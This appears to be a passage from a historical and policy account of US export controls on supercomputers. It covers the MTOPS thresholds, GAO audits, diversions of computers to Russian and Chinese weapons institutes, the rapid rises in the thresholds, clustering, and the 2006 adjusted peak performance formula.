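| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and the Middle East | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons-proliferation users, above 7,000 for everyone |
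| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria | Almost always, and officials would normally refuse |

The two higher thresholds match the study's figures. The 7,000 line for civilian buyers in tier 3 was close to the level that the study projected would be uncontrollable by 1997, and the 10,000 line for tier 2 was where the group of military operations began. But officials also required a licence for military buyers from 2,000 MTOPS upwards, although computers of up to 4,000 or 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable according to the study. When the auditors asked why, officials could not explain the 2,000 figure or produce any document that did.

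Suppose an American company wants to sell an oil company in Russia a computer that it rates at 6,000 MTOPS. Russia is in tier 3, and 6,000 lies between the tier's two thresholds, so whether the sale needs a licence depends on the buyer. Under the 1996 rule the exporter, not the government, decides whether the oil company is a genuine civilian user. Commerce has published a guide to warning signs and will look into a doubtful buyer if the exporter asks. If the exporter concludes that the buyer is civilian, it ships the computer without a licence and records the date, the end use, and the names and addresses of the buyer and any intermediary.

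The same computer would need a licence if the customer were a shipyard building submarines, and an 8,000 MTOPS machine would need one if the customer were the oil company. A Polish buyer could get either machine without a licence, and an Iranian buyer could expect to get neither.

Once the computer is in Russia, the oil company might add processors and raise its performance to 9,000 MTOPS. The exporter would not have exceeded the threshold, because the rule applied to the machine as shipped. GAO asked the agencies whether countries of concern had upgraded American computers this way and received no evidence that they had. The buyer could also pass the machine to someone else. American restrictions on re-export still applied, but foreign officials told GAO that they did not enforce them on American computers exported without a licence.

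Computer companies welcomed the change, but opponents of proliferation disliked it, especially the part that left sellers to judge buyers. In 1997 the opponents learned that American computers had reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and Congress soon required exporters to notify Commerce before tier 3 sales above 2,000 MTOPS.

### The dispute over the evidence

Senator Thad Cochran, who chaired a Senate subcommittee on proliferation, asked GAO to examine the basis for the 1996 decision. GAO published its report and testified on 16 September 1998. The audit assessed whether officials had enough information to choose the thresholds, not what the thresholds should have been. GAO found that the decision rested mainly on the Stanford study, which had two serious gaps.

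The auditors found no empirical evidence or analysis behind the study's conclusion that computers up to a certain performance level could not be controlled, although the study had drawn on market information from computer companies. Its criteria were also vague. The study said that tracking might become difficult at 200 units or at several thousand, which is a wide range for a figure that helps to set a national threshold. It also assumed a certain amount of leakage and said that the cost of stopping it was no longer tolerable, without estimating that cost.

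William Reinsch, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, responded at the hearing, which is recorded in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999). He said that the authors had confidential sales data from individual companies that they were not free to print, and that the 1998 study was more detailed. He also told the senators to look at the marketplace, where Goodman's 1995 forecast had come true. The auditors had the stronger argument on the confidential data because, however good it may have been, nobody outside could check it, and the authors had said in 1995 that they wanted an open and repeatable method.

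In the 1998 study, Goodman and his co-authors discussed a licensing change under which officials would judge each computer by the highest performance it could reach after upgrades, instead of its performance when shipped. GAO observed that this would make some supposedly uncontrollable computers controllable again. If so, the limit of controllability depends partly on how officials write the rule, and anyone estimating it should state which rule they assume.

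The auditors also applied the statutory test of foreign availability and concluded that the computers did not meet it, because tier 3 countries could not readily get machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions. American subsidiaries dominated sales abroad. Three Japanese companies competed worldwide, but two reported no sales to tier 3 countries and the third did not give usable figures. One German company had made several sales to tier 3 countries, and a British one had never sold outside the European Union. Japan, Germany and Britain all had export controls similar to the American ones. Among the tier 3 countries, China had built a small number of machines of about 2,500 MTOPS, and India a small number of about 2,000. An Energy Department official said that Russia had never built one above 2,000.

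Reinsch largely accepted this, saying it was "probably a fair judgment" that foreign availability did not meet the statutory standard. But he thought GAO had asked the wrong question, because the availability of chips mattered more than that of finished computers. Officials had effectively decontrolled all but the most advanced chips since about 1989, many countries made them, and a high-performance computer was largely a lot of chips made to work together. China needed to make only a dozen machines, without having to compete with IBM. Reinsch expected Korean, Taiwanese and European companies to fill these markets within 9 to 12 months if Congress kept American firms out.

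The Chinese and Indian computers both relied on American technology, and the Indian one used American microprocessors. Those parts weaken the case under the foreign availability test, but for Reinsch they strengthened it, because they showed that a country could buy the parts and build the machine itself. His dozen machines would also fail the test's quantity requirement. They may be enough for a weapons laboratory, but they are far too few for an army that wants to use such computers in the field.

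His forecast about new competitors is plausible but harder to assess, because he gave the senators no evidence for his estimate of 9 to 12 months. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had pointed out to the auditors that the United States itself helped to create foreign availability by exporting computers and parts.

The other gap was the lack of a threat analysis. Commerce and Defense had asked for the Stanford study to assess how countries of concern could use powerful computers for military purposes, but it covered only American uses. Goodman said the government did not collect the necessary data, and the study recommended that it start. The executive branch then went ahead without doing its own threat analysis. Defense insisted it had taken the risks into account, but the auditors replied that they had seen no study or document that did so, apart from some general rankings of countries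 and information on American military applications.

In June 1998 the Energy Department finished such an analysis for nuclear weapons, at the request of a House committee. The department concluded that powerful computers would help China's programme most, especially if a treaty banned nuclear tests, and that India and Pakistan could now make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS because they had fresh data from their tests that May. A country just starting a nuclear programme would need only personal computers.

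Reinsch admitted that officials had first asked what they could control and only then looked at national security, the opposite of the order the auditors wanted. He said that people could design a nuclear weapon on an office PC, and that selling PCs therefore had an adverse effect on security, but there was not much anyone could do about it. He compared the debate to a T-shirt reading "It sank. Get over it," which a man had printed during the fuss over the film *Titanic*.

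The order makes sense if the finding about control is right, because the damage a sale would do is no reason to require a licence if the control cannot stop the sale. But the whole decision then depends on the claim that the computers are uncontrollable, which had the least published evidence.

It also assumes that a control either works or does not, when in practice a control may only cause delay. Both sides cited India, which tried to buy a Cray supercomputer around 1990 and went through about four years of licence review. Johnston reports that the deal collapsed in 1993, after Indian engineers had built their own supercomputer, which they then marketed against Cray. For the industry this was a lost sale and a new competitor. Opponents of proliferation answered that India had spent four years without the machine and had to build its own because nobody else would sell it one. The Stanford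 authors thought it useful to force adversaries to spend more time and money than American users did, though they believed this difference shrank quickly below the limit of controllability.

GAO recommended that Defense assess how each country of concern could use powerful computers and what performance levels those uses would require. It also recommended that Commerce and other agencies consider licensing computers by the highest performance they could be upgraded to, or modifying machines for tier 3 countries so that buyers could not upgrade them past the permitted level. Defense replied that it had already made the assessment in 1995 and would consider further safeguards in its next review.

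## Unlicensed sales, congressional review and rapid increases, 1996 to 2002

The 1996 rule sharply reduced the government's licensing work. Commerce received 459 applications to export high-performance computers in fiscal year 1995 and 125 in fiscal year 1997, and its approvals fell from 395 to 42, according to GAO's 1998 audit. The auditors cautioned that the new thresholds might not explain the whole drop. American companies still shipped 77 of the machines to China and 19 to India between January 1996 and September 1997, all without individual licences.

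Companies selling to countries such as Russia and China, where the threshold depended on the buyer, now had to judge whether a customer was civilian. Some industry and government officials told the auditors that companies did not know enough to do this, particularly in China. Company records often did not show who the customer was. One company reported a single intermediary although it used several resellers. Another submitted statements from its resellers and listed the end use of several machines as "resale". A third company's contracts required resellers to identify the final customer, so better records were possible.

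### The computers in Sarov and Changsha

Arzamas-16, in the town now called Sarov, was the Russian nuclear weapons laboratory that obtained American computers. Soviet scientists had designed their hydrogen bomb there. The US government had refused several Russian requests for computers for nuclear work before the laboratory got IBM machines by evading the licence requirement, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress by McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006). They put the number of machines at 16, while GAO counted 17. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations of export law and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

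American officials wanted the computers back but did not get them. After two years of negotiation, Russia agreed to move them from the weapons laboratory to a new commercial computing centre, which opened in Sarov in October 1999.

In the Chinese case, American officials discovered a Sun Microsystems computer at the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology, a weapons research centre run by the Chinese army. One of Sun's distributors in Hong Kong had allegedly sold it to the institute in 1997 without a licence. Unlike the previous case, this one ended with China returning the computer to the United States that November.

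Under the 1996 rule, both sales needed licences if the computers were above 2,000 MTOPS, because the rule still required licences for sales to weapons laboratories and armies. The rule's weakness was that an official would see the buyer's name before the computer left only if the seller had doubts and asked, whereas an official sees every name when all buyers in a country need licences.

### The 1998 act

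In November 1997, Congress passed the *National Defense Authorization Act* for fiscal year 1998, which restored some of that checking for exports of computers above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3, the group that included Russia and China.

An exporter now had to notify the Commerce Department before each such sale. If an American company wanted to sell a 5,000 MTOPS computer to a Chinese university in 1998, for example, Commerce, Defense, State and Energy had ten days after the notice to look into the university, using intelligence that the company could not see. The company could ship if none of them objected, but if any one objected in writing, it had to apply for a licence.

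After the sale, Commerce had to send someone to check on the computer. GAO thought these visits were of limited use. An inspector could confirm that the computer was where it should be, but Energy Department laboratory officials said a user could easily hide what it was doing with the machine, and the inspectors had no computer training. China had allowed no visits until June 1998, when it reportedly agreed to them. A Commerce official testified that more than 700 checks in China were outstanding by January 2002, including some for computers too old to still be controlled. The Chinese government decided when inspectors could come.

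The act also made the President justify any increase in the threshold. He had to send Congress a report that covered three things:

1. how far computers between the old and new thresholds were available from other countries;
2. all the militarily significant uses to which such computers could be put;
3. how those uses would affect American national security.

Congress required less on availability than it had in the 1979 foreign availability test. The President had to address availability but, as GAO pointed out in 1999, did not have to find that the computers came from non-American producers or contained non-American chips.

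Congress also gave itself time to react to increases in the notice threshold, which could take effect only six months after the President's report, although he could raise the licence threshold at once. When President Clinton raised the licence threshold for tier 3 to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, the notice threshold stayed at 12,500 until the following February. In autumn 2000, a company could sell a 20,000 MTOPS computer to a Chinese bank without a licence but still had to notify Commerce first. *High Performance Computers* (2002), a chapter of Commerce's annual report on foreign policy controls, attributes the delay to the six-month waiting period.

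The departments rarely objected. GAO found that they approved 4,092 computers for tier 3 countries from the passage of the act to August 1999, including 1,924 for China and 503 for Russia. Only 141 had gone through licensing because of a possibly sensitive buyer or use, and 79 of those were for India. GAO treated the 141 as an estimate of the exports that might be going to military or weapons users. Commerce called the estimate misleading because it reflected suspicions, not findings. That objection is reasonable, but the estimate could also be too low, since it would omit any military user whom nobody recognized.

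### What the Cox Committee alleged

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a select committee, chaired by Christopher Cox, after allegations that two American satellite companies had passed technology to China. The committee also looked into computers and published a declassified version of its report in May 1999. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe the 1998 act as partly a response to this report, but Congress had passed the act eighteen months before the declassified version was published.

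The committee alleged that Chinese buyers had got around the controls and that American officials had not properly monitored or enforced them. It estimated that China might have received about 600 high-performance computers from the United States since 1996, almost all without licences. It said that Chinese users were linking smaller computers to get more computing power, and that officials could not reliably separate private Chinese companies from state enterprises with military ties. It also warned that Chinese students with access to powerful computers at American laboratories and universities might be working for Chinese intelligence.

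Its most serious claim was that China had been using high-performance computers in its nuclear weapons programme. The committee presented this as its judgment and conceded that little was known about how China used the machines. The Energy Department had concluded in 1998 that such computers could help Chinese weapons designers, but that does not establish that particular American machines did. Few people could settle the matter, because China had blocked inspections for years and an inspection would not have revealed what a computer was calculating.

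The committee recommended a yearly assessment of the threat from computer exports to China and a law requiring China to permit transparent checks on how it used the computers. If China refused, the committee wanted the United States to lower the thresholds for sales to it. The Clinton administration agreed that the computers should go to commercial users and that American officials needed to visit licensed machines. But it said that no country would accept inspections without notice, and that it would be wasteful to visit every site regardless of the buyer's business or how often officials had already visited. In July, two months after the committee published its report, Clinton raised the thresholds for Russia and China.

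### American subsidiaries as foreign suppliers

In September 1998, GAO found that foreign suppliers could not readily replace American ones in tier 3 countries. In a companion report issued the same day, it reported that the American subsidiaries that dominated sales abroad competed mainly with each other. The subsidiaries did not report losing any tier 3 sales to foreign companies, and none complained of losing sales because American export rules delayed delivery.

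If most of the sellers quoting prices to a Chinese buyer in Frankfurt were German branches of American companies, those branches had to follow American export rules, and any new licence requirement from Washington would apply to them too. The number of sellers would then be a poor guide to whether the buyer could get a computer that the United States did not want it to have. For this reason, the 1979 test required a source outside American control.

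Commerce replied that foreign availability was a "Cold War concept" that made little sense in globalized markets. It preferred to consider whether computers were available worldwide, regardless of who made them. The auditors answered that Congress had kept foreign availability in the law, and that Commerce itself had told Congress in March 1998 that effective controls had to be set above the level of foreign availability.

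The two sides largely agreed on the facts. A computer can be available worldwide even if no foreign company makes it, and the Stanford study's limit of controllability does not depend on a foreign maker either. Worldwide availability may be the better guide to whether a control can still work, because a computer sold freely in Germany can end up elsewhere. But it is not evidence that a foreign competitor will fill an order that an American company is not allowed to fill.

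### The thresholds for Russia and China

From 1996 to January 2002 officials set six successive licence thresholds for tier 3. The figures are in MTOPS.

| Announced | Military and weapons users | Other buyers | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1995, in force January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 | The Stanford study expected machines of about 7,000 to be uncontrollable by 1997. Officials could not explain the 2,000. |
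| July 1999 | 6,500, from January 2000 | 12,300 | Computers with four and eight Intel processors, expected in mid-2000, would reach about these levels. |
| February 2000 | 12,500, from August 2000 | 20,000 | Industry expected faster mass-market processors within six months. |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | An eight-processor computer of 26,000 would be widely available in early 2001. |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | Clinton wanted to end the controls because they lacked a meaningful standard, but the 1998 act required him to keep them. |
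| January 2002, in force March 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | Servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002. |

The separate threshold for military buyers ended in August 2000, so they then faced the same performance limit as civilian buyers, although exporters still had to notify Commerce of the larger sales.

The last three increases came quickly. The threshold rose from 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000 to 190,000 in January 2002, a 6.8-fold increase in about 17 months. That is about 2.8 doublings, or one roughly every six months.

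Ordinary chips improved much more slowly. In August 2000, the fastest mass-market processor performed at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, according to GAO. The Itanium, on which officials based the 2002 increase, reached about 6,500, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. Chip performance therefore rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2, while the threshold rose almost sevenfold. Even in 2004, most new desktop computers reached only 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS.

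Most of the rest of the increase came from officials' choice of a larger reference computer. In August 2000 their reference machine had eight processors and a performance of 26,000 MTOPS, or about 3,250 per processor. For 2002 they chose one with 32 processors and about 190,000 MTOPS, or roughly 5,900 per processor. Performance per processor had risen by a factor of 1.8, while the number of processors had quadrupled. If officials had kept to eight processors, the same reasoning would have given a threshold of around 50,000 MTOPS.

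The pace looks more reasonable over the whole period. For civilian buyers, the threshold rose from 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS in six years, doubling about every 15 months, which was not far from the rate at which chips were improving. Officials had left it unchanged from 1996 to 1999, and by October 1999 a single processor from Motorola or AMD exceeded the 2,000 MTOPS limit for military buyers, so part of the later increase was catching up. For military buyers, though, the threshold rose 95-fold over the six years, doubling about every 11 months.

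### "Widely available" and "uncontrollable"

Clinton justified the July 1999 increase by telling Congress that computers below the new thresholds were so widely available that nobody could control them. GAO agreed that processors were getting faster and companies sold them widely, mostly without licences. But it could not assess whether whole computers at the new thresholds were uncontrollable, because no law or regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable" and the administration had not explained how it applied the terms. Officials said they had relied on the two Stanford studies, but GAO found those too general to provide a measurable standard.

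The auditors used the eight-processor computer as an example because it was the basis for the 12,300 MTOPS threshold. Companies had introduced such machines with Intel Pentium chips only that summer. The President's report suggested that owners could add processors without the maker's help, but three of the largest companies selling these computers said customers had to come back to them to have the chips modified first. The Defense Department said companies would produce four- and eight-processor systems in the millions, but an industry study the department had used forecast fewer than 200,000 eight-processor systems and about 550,000 four-processor systems in 2000.

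Defense seems to have exaggerated, but the lower figures do not prove the auditors' point. The 1995 Stanford study gave only vague figures for when tracking becomes difficult, the highest being several thousand units, and a product selling anything near 200,000 a year was far past that. However, buyers had to return to the maker for upgrades, which gave companies some hold over them, and most of the machines would go to the United States and its close allies. A definition would have required officials to say how much each of these facts counted.

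GAO recommended that Commerce write a definition. Commerce replied that the terms required judgment and that it would explore the idea while working with Congress on a new export law. More than two years later, GAO noted that "widely available" was still undefined.

### The 32-processor Itanium forecast

Officials usually based an increase on computers that were not yet on sale. This was sensible because the next generation might arrive before a new threshold was fully in force, but it made the threshold depend on forecasts from companies that wanted to sell the computers.

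In August 2001 the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an alliance of computer companies and trade associations, wrote to Commerce asking for a higher threshold. Industry representatives told Defense officials that 32-processor Itanium servers would flood the market in early 2002, that China was the important long-term market, and that foreign competitors would take it if the threshold stayed the same. In December the Bush administration sent Congress a report that named ten manufacturers of such servers, and in January it raised the threshold to 190,000.

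GAO contacted all ten companies and found that by May 2002 only Unisys was making a 32-processor Itanium server. Bull, Compaq, Dell, Fujitsu-Siemens, Hitachi, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Mitsubishi and NEC were not. Some planned to start in 2003 or later, and others had no plans to make one, because there was too little software and too small a market for such powerful machines. According to a market research firm, none shipped in the first quarter of 2002, when they were supposed to be widely available.

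The forecast was therefore wrong on timing and looks wrong on the number of suppliers too. Five of the ten companies were based wholly or partly abroad, and none of those five was making the server. Commerce conceded that the market might not have developed as quickly as expected.

Commerce could have checked beforehand with a formal assessment of foreign availability. Its officials said they did not do one because industry had made its case informally and the department lacked the resources. Instead they held meetings and looked at manufacturers' websites. The material they collected did not indicate that the ten companies planned to introduce these servers. Commerce had been stricter with makers of semiconductor equipment. It did not accept their case when they presented evidence that foreign competitors were selling to controlled destinations.

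The commercial harm from waiting would probably have been small. In 2001 companies applied for 16 licences to export computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and Commerce approved 15 of them, including six for China. According to the Defense Department, Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no such systems to China, Russia or India that year.

### Military uses

In 1999 the administration told Congress that the military used computers of every performance level, so there was no threshold below which they were harmless. It said the computers it was freeing from controls had military uses including aircraft design, radar and anti-submarine sensors, and that it would have had to control them if they had not been so widely available.

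In February 2000, GAO told senators that engineers had designed the Joint Strike Fighter, a new combat aircraft, on computers of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, which Russian and Chinese military buyers could by then get without a licence. It also said that submarine designers had simulated how sound travels through structures and water on a 21,000 MTOPS machine, just above the new civilian threshold of 20,000.

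The reports to Congress did not become more thorough as the thresholds rose. The 1998 Stanford study listed 172 military applications that people had run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. GAO could find only 22 applications in the August 2000 report, which justified that threshold. Defense officials had used three of the study's ten categories and said they lacked the resources for their own review. The study recorded which computers people had used, not the least powerful ones that would have worked, but 47 of the applications had run on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the August decision opened to civilian buyers.

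GAO reported that by 2002, computers at or below the new threshold could meet 98 per cent of the Defense Department's own computing needs. Defense officials said they had chosen 190,000 based on the market and what they believed they could control. They told the auditors that a full list of military applications might be impossible to compile and would be of doubtful value.

The administration addressed the third subject, the effect on national security, least well, and in 1999 it discussed the health of the computer industry instead. Defense and Commerce argued that this was the real security issue, because American forces depended on an industry that needed worldwide sales to keep its technical lead. The auditors agreed that economic strength mattered, but pointed out that Congress had asked about the military use of the exported computers. They also noted that tier 3 countries had taken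 only 6 per cent of American high-performance computer exports between January 1996 and September 1997, so licences for those sales could hardly have been a heavy burden on the industry as a whole.

In December 2001 the Bush administration wrote that powerful computers would be of little or no value to countries that lacked experience in using them. That argument did not address Russia and China. The year before, the Clinton administration had said that both countries had the expertise to use such computers for submarines, advanced aircraft and other weapons. In April 2001 the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons had concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help Chinese designers. The Defense Intelligence Agency warned that states could use computers to replace some weapons tests and manufacturing that American intelligence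 could otherwise observe.

### Clusters of ordinary computers

The administration's argument about clustering was stronger than its Itanium forecast. Buyers could link many ordinary computers into a cluster, using software to divide a problem among them. Licensing the most powerful single computers would achieve little if anybody could get the same power from uncontrolled ones.

Commerce's technical advisory committee reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory confirmed this in February 2000. At the time, even civilian buyers in Russia or China needed a licence for computers above 20,000 MTOPS. Clusters already existed in India, including one at the Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research. In December 2000 GAO concluded that the control system was ineffective because it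 could not stop countries of concern from linking smaller machines. It also criticized the administration for not telling Congress that clusters had already passed the new thresholds.

But a cluster was harder to run than to build. Los Alamos National Laboratory officials explained that someone had to schedule hundreds of separate problems and move data between computers, disks and storage. Makers of large commercial machines supplied software that did this automatically, but operators of home-made clusters had to do it by hand.

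This let the two sides draw opposite conclusions in 2002. Commerce quoted GAO's words from 2000 and said that the analyses required by the 1998 act did not account for clustering. GAO replied that clusters were still slower and required more effort from their users, and that a threshold of 190,000 let users avoid both drawbacks by buying the finished machine. It cited an October 2001 Defense Department study, which found that clusters did not match the overall performance of single machines from American vendors and should not be used to justify removing controls on all classes of powerful computers.

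The State Department gave the fullest defence of the decision. It admitted that there were gaps in the report to Congress but thought the main conclusion still held. It argued that clusters could do the same work as controlled machines in the vast majority of applications, except for a few that were difficult to divide among many computers. Nuclear weapons design could be done on slower systems, it said, and Los Alamos and Livermore were moving to clusters themselves. Some of the countries under control might be among the best at writing the software clusters needed. State also responded to the 98 per cent figure, arguing that if nearly all American military computing ran below the threshold, the auditors should have asked what purpose the remaining controls served.

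Defense officials in two policy and technology offices believed that commercial clustering had made all controls on high-performance computers ineffective, even above 190,000 MTOPS, but officials at the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Defense Technology Security Administration thought that countries of concern still faced significant obstacles.

Both views may be right about different users. A nuclear laboratory with skilled programmers and months to spare loses little by using a cluster, while a military unit that needs an immediate answer, or has nobody to maintain the system, may lose a great deal. To decide which view applied, officials needed to know which countries wanted the computers and for which tasks, an assessment GAO had been requesting since 1998. The administration also weakened its case by barely arguing it at the time. In the December 2001 report, it told Congress only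 that it would consider clustering in a later review.

### The allies' threshold

The last increase also widened the gap between the American threshold and that of the allies. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which 33 countries had set up in 1996 to coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods after CoCom ended, still had a threshold of 28,000 MTOPS. GAO noted that American exporters could sell a wider range of computers without a licence than their foreign rivals. This advantage weakens the companies' warning that foreign competitors were about to take the market, at least where those competitors came from member countries such as Japan, Germany and France.

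Commerce disputed the comparison, saying that the American control level was still formally the same as Wassenaar's and that computers up to 190,000 MTOPS simply qualified for an exception to the licence requirement. The auditors replied that this made no practical difference to an exporter. Commerce's better point was that most Wassenaar members wanted to remove computer hardware from the control list altogether, and the European Union had proposed abolishing the MTOPS limit. The United States had refused, partly because the 1998 act obliged it to use MTOPS, and had urged the others to raise the limit to 190,000 instead.

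GAO suggested that Congress require the administration to comply fully with the law before it raised or abolished the threshold again. Congress never did, and GAO later closed the suggestion as not implemented. Congress also kept the review it had created. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the computer provisions of the 1998 act.

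## Changing the measure of performance in 2006

From 1991 officials set computer thresholds using a measure called composite theoretical performance (CTP), expressed in MTOPS. By 2001 the Defense Department, many computer companies and an outside commission had decided that CTP was a poor guide to what a computer could do. They disagreed about what should replace it, and officials kept using it until 2006.

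### What CTP counted and left out

An exporter calculated a computer's CTP from its specifications, without running any program on it. The calculation started with the number of operations each processor could theoretically perform per second, then used a formula to combine the figures for all the processors. According to GAO, the result depended heavily, perhaps entirely, on the processor's clock rate.

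CTP was a peak that real programs seldom reach, because processors often have to wait for data. It did not account for how long processors took to fetch data from memory, how they were connected to each other, or how fast data moved along the machine's internal wiring. In December 1997 government officials, companies and academics met under Defense Department auspices to check CTP against computers that customers were using. They found that real performance could differ from the CTP figure by a factor of two, and thought the gap might grow.

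CTP also counted operations that were of little use for scientific simulations, which usually need 64-bit numbers carrying about 16 decimal digits. Sound and video can use much shorter numbers, and by the late 1990s chip makers had added multimedia instructions that let cheap processors handle several of these at once. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the rule that replaced CTP, counting these operations overstated the scientific capability of ordinary processors by as much as a factor of two.

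CTP was also designed to ignore the programs a buyer could run, although better software can double a computer's speed on some tasks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) explains that a rating for export control has to be easy to complete, independent of software, open to government audit, and a single number. An exporter cannot know what software a customer will install later, so no one could check a rating that depended on it.

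### Ordinary processors against a vector machine

The most serious fault concerned vector computers, the purpose-built machines that companies such as Cray and NEC sold to weapons laboratories and weather services. A vector processor applies one instruction to a row of numbers, while an ordinary (scalar) processor handles them one or a few at a time. On many scientific problems, vector machines run close to their theoretical peak speed, while scalar machines fall far short of theirs.

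The bureau's guide includes an NEC SX-8 with eight vector processors, each capable of 16 billion 64-bit operations a second, and an SGI Altix 3700 with 64 Intel Itanium 2 processors, each capable of 6.4 billion. The NEC's theoretical peak is 128 billion operations a second and the Altix's is 410 billion, or 3.2 times as high. But officials estimated that, on the applications that concerned them, vector machines delivered about 90 per cent of their peak and other machines roughly 30 per cent. By those estimates the two computers would perform almost equally, with the NEC delivering about 115 billion operations a second and the Altix about 123 billion.

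CTP made no such adjustment, and it also counted the Itaniums' operations on short numbers. A CTP threshold set between the two machines would probably have required a licence for the Altix but not for the NEC.

### What the critics wanted instead

The Defense Department had supported MTOPS controls for years, but in February 2001 it released a study concluding that by late 1999 buyers could easily get round them, according to Nextgov's *Export limits may shift to software* (2001). The study recommended abandoning MTOPS controls on powerful computers and protecting the software that the government used for national security work. It argued that a fast computer is of limited use to a weapons designer without highly specialised programs, which few people have. Companies were selling the hardware worldwide, but the government could still guard its own programs.

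A commission convened by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, went further that spring by seeking to end dual-use controls on computer hardware altogether. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson's summary of its report, the commission objected that MTOPS was a static measure that could not account for clusters or for computers working together over the internet, and that "neither MTOPS nor any other parameter" could adequately measure the performance of such systems. Like the Clinton administration, it counted a strong computer industry as part of national security.

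Companies agreed that MTOPS was obsolete. The Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, the alliance that had lobbied for the 2002 increase, quoted GAO's criticisms of the measure in *What Experts Say*. But the industry did not agree on a replacement. Some people wanted officials to keep raising the MTOPS limit, and others wanted no limit at all.

A Commerce advisory committee of industry and government members looked at several substitutes, which GAO described in 2000:

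- **Counting processors.** Officials might require a licence for any machine with eight or more, for example. This was simple, and the rule would not need rewriting each time chips got faster. But the committee said that it was no more accurate than MTOPS, and experts did not agree on what counted as one processor.
- **Running a standard test program**, such as Linpack, which measures how fast a computer solves a large set of equations. The result changes with the operating system, which the exporter may not know. Some companies also expected designers to find ways around any test that officials chose.
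- **Measuring power consumption** relative to performance and the size of the box. The committee rejected this quickly, because two equally fast computers could score differently if one had a bigger case.

Other experts proposed rolling thresholds. Sandia National Laboratory suggested that every six months officials identify which American processors had entered mass production and set the limit at a multiple of one such processor's performance. Another idea was to require export licences only for computers fast enough for the Top500, a public ranking of the world's most powerful machines, or for its top 250 or 100. This resembles the 1991 proposal to control the top few per cent of computers. One American official objected that a limit based on sales would not be based on national security interests.

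McLoughlin and Fergusson report that supporters of MTOPS thought an imperfect benchmark was better than none, because everyone involved could at least use the same number. Congress had also written MTOPS into the 1998 act, so officials could not simply drop it.

### The new formula

GAO had recommended in 2000 that Commerce convene a panel of experts, and Commerce did so in 2004. That same year, the Defense and Energy Departments reviewed the computers that the government used. The advisory committee that had studied the alternatives developed a new formula, adjusted peak performance (APP). The United States and Japan proposed it to the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2005, the members accepted it that December, and the American rule took effect on 24 April 2006.

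APP counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. For each processor, the exporter multiplies the clock frequency by the number of these operations the processor can complete per cycle, which gives its peak rate, R. The exporter then multiplies R by a weight, W, and adds up the processors:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

The unit of performance is the weighted teraflop (WT), a trillion weighted operations per second. The weight, W, is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. A vector processor must have vector instructions, at least two vector units, and at least eight vector registers (small, fast stores) that each hold at least 64 numbers. The multimedia instructions in ordinary chips do not meet these requirements.

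The Cray XT3, which uses AMD Opteron processors, illustrates the calculation. Each Opteron runs at 2.6 billion cycles a second and completes two operations per cycle, so R is 5.2 billion operations a second, or 0.0052 teraflops. The Opteron is not a vector processor, so its rate is weighted by 0.3, which gives 0.00156 WT. An XT3 with 1,024 Opterons has an APP of 1.597 WT. That exceeds the new American threshold of 0.75 WT for countries such as China, India and Russia, so an exporter would need a licence to send the machine to any of them.

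Exporters must add up all the processors only if specially designed hardware links them, as in the Cray. If the links are standard products such as Ethernet, the system's APP is that of its fastest single unit. The bureau said this followed past practice under CTP.

| Computer | Processors | Peak rate of each, in teraflops | Weight | APP in WT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC SX-8 | 8 | 0.0160 | 0.9 | 0.1152 |
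| SGI Altix 3700 | 64 | 0.0064 | 0.3 | 0.1229 |
| Cray XT3 | 1,024 | 0.0052 | 0.3 | 1.5974 |
| Opteron servers linked by Ethernet | 1,024, in 256 servers | 0.0052 | 0.3 | 0.0062 |

The last two machines have the same number of equally fast processors, but the Cray's rating is 256 times as high. The Cray is better for problems whose parts have to exchange data constantly. The cluster may do nearly as well on a problem that divides into independent pieces, though, and its owner could add servers indefinitely without changing its rating. Officials had little choice, because requiring export licenses for clusters would have meant requiring them for ordinary servers.

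APP was a smaller improvement than its supporters sometimes implied. It kept calculations on short numbers from inflating a computer's score and treated vector machines more fairly, and exporters could usually calculate it from published specifications. But it still ignored memory speed and software, and its only test of the links between processors was whether they were standard products. The two weights were averages over a range of programs, and the bureau called the 0.3 weight a rough approximation.

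Like the old rule, the new one rated a machine by its performance when shipped, provided that only the manufacturer or its agent could make it faster later.

### The 0.75 WT threshold

The Bureau of Industry and Security said it had considered the computers the government bought and tested, what officials could control, what countries such as China could build themselves, and fairness between competing products. It specifically mentioned the Chinese clusters of ordinary processors then on the Top500 list. Officials had largely ignored such clusters when setting the old limit, but now used them to help justify a higher one.

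The change of formula also relaxed the control. The previous limit, 190,000 MTOPS, corresponded to a server with 32 Itanium processors. On the guide's figures, 32 of the faster Itanium 2 processors come to 0.061 WT, so the new threshold was at least 12 times as high for this type of machine. An exporter could send China a single computer with 390 of these processors without needing a licence on performance grounds. The limit for vector machines was tighter, at 52 of the NEC processors. The bureau expected licence applications for powerful computers to fall by about 90 per cent, although that meant only six fewer over the next six months.

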